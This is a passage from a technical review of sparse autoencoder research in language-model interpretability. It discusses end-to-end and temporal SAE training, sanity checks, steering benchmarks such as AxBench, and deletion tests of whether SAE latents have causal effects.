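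If the labels are right, the adjective latent acts through attention, and the explanation for the missing features loses its main support. The latent could work this way because the weights that attention gives to different tokens add up to 1. If a clamp adds the same vector at every token, attention passes on the same linear transformation of that vector however it distributes its weights. Such a signal could satisfy a linearity term quite well. Menon and colleagues have published their code, so rerunning this calculation should settle the matter.

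### Training on the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had already taken a more direct approach in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which replaced the reconstruction error altogether. They ran the language model on the SAE's output and trained the SAE to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original ones, with an L1 penalty for sparsity. A constant g would fail badly under this objective because the original probabilities vary from token to token.

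The English fragment has ten adjectives, which are interchangeable in the grammar. An ordinary SAE lowers its error by recording which one is present. Doing so should not lower an end-to-end SAE's loss, so that SAE can use its limited number of active latents to represent features that the model uses.

In GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE used an average of 69 active latents per token, and an end-to-end SAE achieved about the same prediction loss with 28. However, an end-to-end SAE can preserve the output by making the later layers compute it differently from how they normally would. The activations in later layers were much further from the originals, and SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different latents, both of which suggested that this was happening. Adding a penalty on the errors in later layers largely fixed both problems, with 37 active latents per token. Braun and colleagues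 prefer this variant, and its latents were no harder to interpret in automated scoring.

The training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as usual, but the extra time may be avoidable. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a faster method that trains an SAE on reconstruction as usual, then briefly fine-tunes it on reconstruction and output together. The gains were slightly larger than those from full end-to-end training.

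These results show that the SAE's latents together preserve the output more efficiently, but they don't guarantee that a particular latent with a convincing label will do what the label implies. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, found this problem in a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. Their ordinary SAE had a latent for bright events with little noise. Removing it changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that fire about equally often. They then trained dictionaries to preserve the predicted direction. These dictionaries contained latents with causal effects, but the researchers couldn't name any of those latents.

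Training an SAE on the model's output may therefore produce latents that the model uses but people can't label, because a model's computation needn't divide into parts that people have words for. The toy English model is a favourable case because the grammar's categories determine what comes next.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also found a latent with a large effect and a misleading label. Its average activity rose with the brightness of the event, and setting it to zero increased the error by 15 degrees on bright, clean events. Raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse. The part of the model that predicts direction evidently doesn't use this latent as a measure of brightness, but works best when the latent has its usual value. An experiment that checked only whether the latent had an effect would have confirmed the wrong explanation, so the specific predictions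 that Menon and colleagues made for each part of speech are valuable.

Their most useful result for the formal languages came from a second output module, which they trained on the same frozen activations to estimate how wrong the predicted direction was. This module did depend on the latent for bright, clean events, so whether a latent is causal depends on the computation being studied. Training an SAE on one output makes sense for explaining that output, but it may discard information that matters for another. That would be a drawback when monitoring a model for behaviour not yet seen.

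### Using the order of the tokens

Other researchers have kept the reconstruction error and changed the assumptions about text built into the SAE. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) observe that the topic of a passage changes slowly while its syntax changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the latents for slow content and add a term that makes these latents similar on adjacent tokens and different on tokens from unrelated texts. The second part of the term prevents the trivial solution in which the latents never change, a safeguard that the causal loss lacks.

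Bhalla and colleagues cite the causal loss as an earlier use of temporal signals, though it uses order less than this implies, since the nearest token can be anywhere in the sequence. Their own term doesn't use the model's output, but it still improved steering. In tests with 30 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, the slow latents gave a better trade-off between changing the content and keeping the text coherent than latents from other SAEs.

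Their explanation for this also partly explains the ungrammatical English sentences. Steering usually holds a latent on for a whole sequence. A latent for a topic is often on for that long anyway, so the activations stay close to normal. Holding an adjective latent on makes them far from normal, since no sentence consists entirely of adjectives. Temporal training would probably help little with the English fragment, where the part of speech changes with almost every word. It might suit the Dyck-2 latent for a depth of 11 or more, which can stay on for long stretches.

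Lubana, who devised the causal loss, has since worked on token order as well. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the standard SAE objective treats the latents at different positions as independent. But in the language models they examined, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, first uses attention to predict as much of an activation as possible from earlier ones, then describes the remainder with a sparse code like an SAE's.

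Lubana and colleagues tested the causal role of the predictable part in one experiment. They arranged words in a graph and gave Gemma 2 2B a long random walk through it, from which the model learned to predict neighbouring words. Replacing the representation of the last word with that of another word in the graph should make the model predict the replacement's neighbours. This worked for 4 of 9 words when they used the predictable part, while the codes from ordinary SAEs didn't allow such edits. They leave systematic interventions during text generation to future work.

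## Do SAEs on large language models show the same weakness?

The transformers in these experiments are tiny, while most SAE research aims to explain language models with billions of parameters. Researchers have criticised SAEs on those models too, arguing that they may miss features the model has, may perform worse than simpler tools, and may find features the model doesn't use. The null results of Menon and colleagues are evidence for the last criticism and have little bearing on the other two.

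The criticisms are independent of each other. An SAE could find every true feature and still steer a model less well than a prompt does, and one that found only a tenth of them might find the most important ones.

### Do SAEs find the true features?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. As in real text, some features were much more common than others, with frequencies from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the way the data was built.

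All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations (always guessing the average would explain 0%). But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations well without them.

Top-k did much better, at 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The top-k results are encouraging for Menon and colleagues, who found nine of their ten listed features with top-k SAEs.

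Korznikov and colleagues doubt that the advantage of top-k extends to real language models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some parts of each SAE at, or close to, random values. These SAEs, including the top-k ones, scored nearly as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones. In one test, a language model described what activates a latent, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted SAEs and 90% for the fully trained ones. But as the paper mainly argues, these tests don't measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features, so a near tie on them can't show that top-k fails to recover them.

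The near tie shows that a plausible label is weak evidence of successful training. Each of these SAEs had 73,728 latents, so some will match a concept by luck. Lucky matches are less likely in the much smaller SAEs for the formal languages, but Menon and colleagues didn't compare those SAEs with a partly random one.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that SAEs miss features because each design can find only concepts arranged in certain ways. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a top-k SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the k largest, which allows more flexible boundaries. However, the fixed k is a problem if some concepts occupy more dimensions than others. In the paper's tests on artificial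 clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, top-k explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

Hindupur and colleagues then reused the English grammar from Menon and colleagues. The parts of speech formed clusters of different dimensions, and top-k needed a different k for each one to bring the error below 5% of its variance. This may partly explain why the English features came from an SAE with k = 128, since a single k has to be large enough for the part of speech that needs the highest k. ReLU latents matched the parts of speech less cleanly, and the best sparsity setting varied between parts of speech. In SpaDE, a new design that activates latents according to distance from learned reference points, the best latents matched parts of speech perfectly. They don't recommend SpaDE for every purpose and warn that its latents can become too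 specialised.

Hindupur and colleagues suggest that such biases may also explain why SAE latents lack causal effects, and cite Menon and colleagues as an example. This explanation doesn't fit the adjective latent very well, because that latent tracked adjectives closely, so the SAE hadn't missed the concept. A better SAE design might still have given the latent a better decoder direction, but the English results for SpaDE only cover when latents fire and how well the SAE reconstructs its input.

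### Do SAEs beat simpler tools?

The best-known comparison is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero.

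| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAEs did worse than a simple difference of averages on both tasks, and much worse than prompting. In the two SAE rows, choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. This is relevant to the problem of unused features because, as in the formal languages, latents that tracked a concept better did not control it better.

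The gap between detection and steering was even larger for the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so the gap is not peculiar to SAEs. The difference of averages steered more than twice as well as the probe, which makes it a better candidate for the comparison missing from the formal-language study.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their labels, which another language model had written and which tended to describe particular words instead of more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents that fire on many tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens in other posts. They removed latents with little predicted effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and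 clamped each one while Gemma 2 9B answered unrelated requests. With a latent for alcohol held high, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

For several of the forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting was still better. In AxBench, LoRA averaged 0.59 on this model and SAEs averaged 0.17.

The comparison somewhat favours SAEs. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the existing labels and had to steer towards each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents that best matched a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but a user may not find one for the particular concept they need. The pair also failed to get good steering from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

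Still, steering became only modestly worse when they chose latents purely by what activates them, without the filter for effects on the output. This counts against the idea that correlation is a poor guide to control.

### Does the model use what SAEs find?

Menon and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in support of their null results. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. If some latents encode only the country, replacing their values for Toronto with their values for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

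They used 40 cities for which the model gave correct answers and trained a selector to choose which latents to replace. For comparison, they did the same with individual neurons and with distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions for this task. These are the results at layer 1 when they tried to change the country while keeping the continent.

| What they replaced | Correct country (%) | Correct continent (%) | Average (%) |
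|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Latents, OpenAI's top-k SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Latents, Bloom's standard SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 |
| Latents, end-to-end SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 |
| Latents, end-to-end SAE with a penalty on later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Replacing latents in the best SAE changed the country in 95% of cases, but the continent came out wrong about half the time. The selector had replaced roughly 70% of the active latents to change the country, so it isn't surprising that other information changed too. The supervised method shows that a much cleaner separation was possible. The SAE failed here because its latents had effects that were too broad, which differs from the failure in the formal languages, where the adjective latent had no visible effect.

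Braun and colleagues trained the two end-to-end SAEs on the model's output. These SAEs did worse than OpenAI's, which was trained only to reconstruct activations. However, running the model on the end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions had already removed between a third and nearly all of its knowledge of which countries the cities are in, so the comparison is a poor test of whether training on the output produces causal latents.

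Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B. A trained SAE scored 0.72, and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73. They conclude that successful edits can't show that an SAE has learned the model's real features.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the restricted SAE was less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows each one a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. That may be enough to influence the model. Learning the directions did make a difference, since the score fell to about 0.56 when the decoder was completely frozen. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it leaves unchanged everything that should stay the same but makes none of the required changes.

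Both experiments replace groups of latents that a selector chose for their effect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to Menon and colleagues' method in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* by deleting one latent at a time. They studied latents that fire on a single word and its close variants, since there is little doubt about what such latents track. They subtracted each latent's contribution from the activation and measured the change in the model's score for that word. As a control, they deleted other latents of similar strength.

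In 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting the single-word latents lowered the score significantly more than deleting the controls. Some combinations gave much clearer results than others.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 |
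| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 |

Many of the effects are small, though. For ordinary nouns, which make up about half of these latents, the score fell by 0.063 on average, lowering the odds of the word by about 6%. For numbers, the average fall was 0.52, or about 41% lower odds. Effects were much larger in late layers than in early ones. Effects as small as those for nouns could have gone unnoticed in the English model.

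When a latent fires on a word, the model is about to predict the next one, so the experiment's score measures how likely the model rates an immediate repeat of the same word. Cho and colleagues chose latents whose decoder directions resemble the word's own embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Subtracting such a direction might lower the word's score even if no later block uses it. They checked this by comparing the latents with others that resembled an embedding equally closely, and the effect remained in eight of nine cases. Still, the test of the adjective latent was more demanding, because that latent had to affect which other words came next.

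Cho and colleagues add that Llama Scope latents seem to be redundant. They write that after a deletion, the word returns to within twice its former rank 96–98% of the time, compared with 62–91% for Gemma Scope. "Returns" is misleading because they calculated the rank at the same layer, directly after the deletion, by converting the activation into word scores as if it were the model's final one. No later block had run that could have restored the rank, so it had not moved much in the first place. Other directions may still have indicated the same word, which would be the kind of redundancy that could hide an effect in the formal languages, or the deleted contribution may have been small.

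In either case, the latents had an effect. Deleting them significantly lowered the word's final score in 59 of the 64 Llama Scope layers, and in a separate check of 2,872 of these latents, 88% of the deletions lowered it. It is also unclear whether the SAEs caused the difference in rank, because the Llama Scope SAEs ran on Llama-type models and the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma models. However, Jørgensen and Hansen had trouble steering with the same Llama Scope SAEs.

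At least some SAE features in large language models therefore have causal effects. We can't assume that all do, because the size of the effect depends on the layer, the kind of word and probably the SAE. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the deletion test for each new family of SAEs, even on the same model.

### Choosing latents by their effects

The way researchers choose latents may explain some of the disagreement. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, start from the words that a latent's direction appears to promote. They give the latent a high input score if it fires on those words, and a high output score if raising its activation makes the model write them. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant to the concept.

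Menon and colleagues chose their latents by what activates them, which on this account is the wrong way to find causal ones. In the English model, the latent that most strongly makes the model write a noun may not be the one that activates on adjectives. Their finding about the adjective latent would still hold, but the same SAE could contain causal latents they never tested.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents that correlate best with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents steered about equally well when their directions were similarly close to a probe's direction. One explanation is that SAEs often split a concept among several latents, so picking only the top-scoring ones leaves out others that are useful.

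These results are hard to reconcile with those of Jørgensen and Hansen, who got good steering from correlation alone. Their latents may have worked because they fire on a large share of the tokens in a post, so they probably track its topic, which affects most of what comes next. A latent that recognises one word is less likely to influence later text. If so, correlation better predicts whether a latent can steer the output when the property lasts through a text than when it is brief, like the part of speech in the English fragment, which can change with each word.

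Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of evidence they have. They distinguish three levels of claim, and evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Observing that a latent fires on adjectives supports a claim about association. Clamping the latent supports a claim about how that edit changes the measured outputs, on average, across the tested prompts. A claim about what a different edit would have done on one particular input needs still more evidence.

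The same standard limits what a null result can show. Joshi and colleagues illustrate how much depends on the choice of test with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Likewise, the null result for the adjective latent supports a claim about one kind of edit and one measurement, not the broader claim that the model makes no use of the latent.

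Joshi and colleagues consider claims at the highest level largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single, well-defined edit. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input and change only one latent between runs, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is harder to know whether the result will hold for another prompt or SAE, and the differences Cho and colleagues found between models and SAE families suggest that it often won't.
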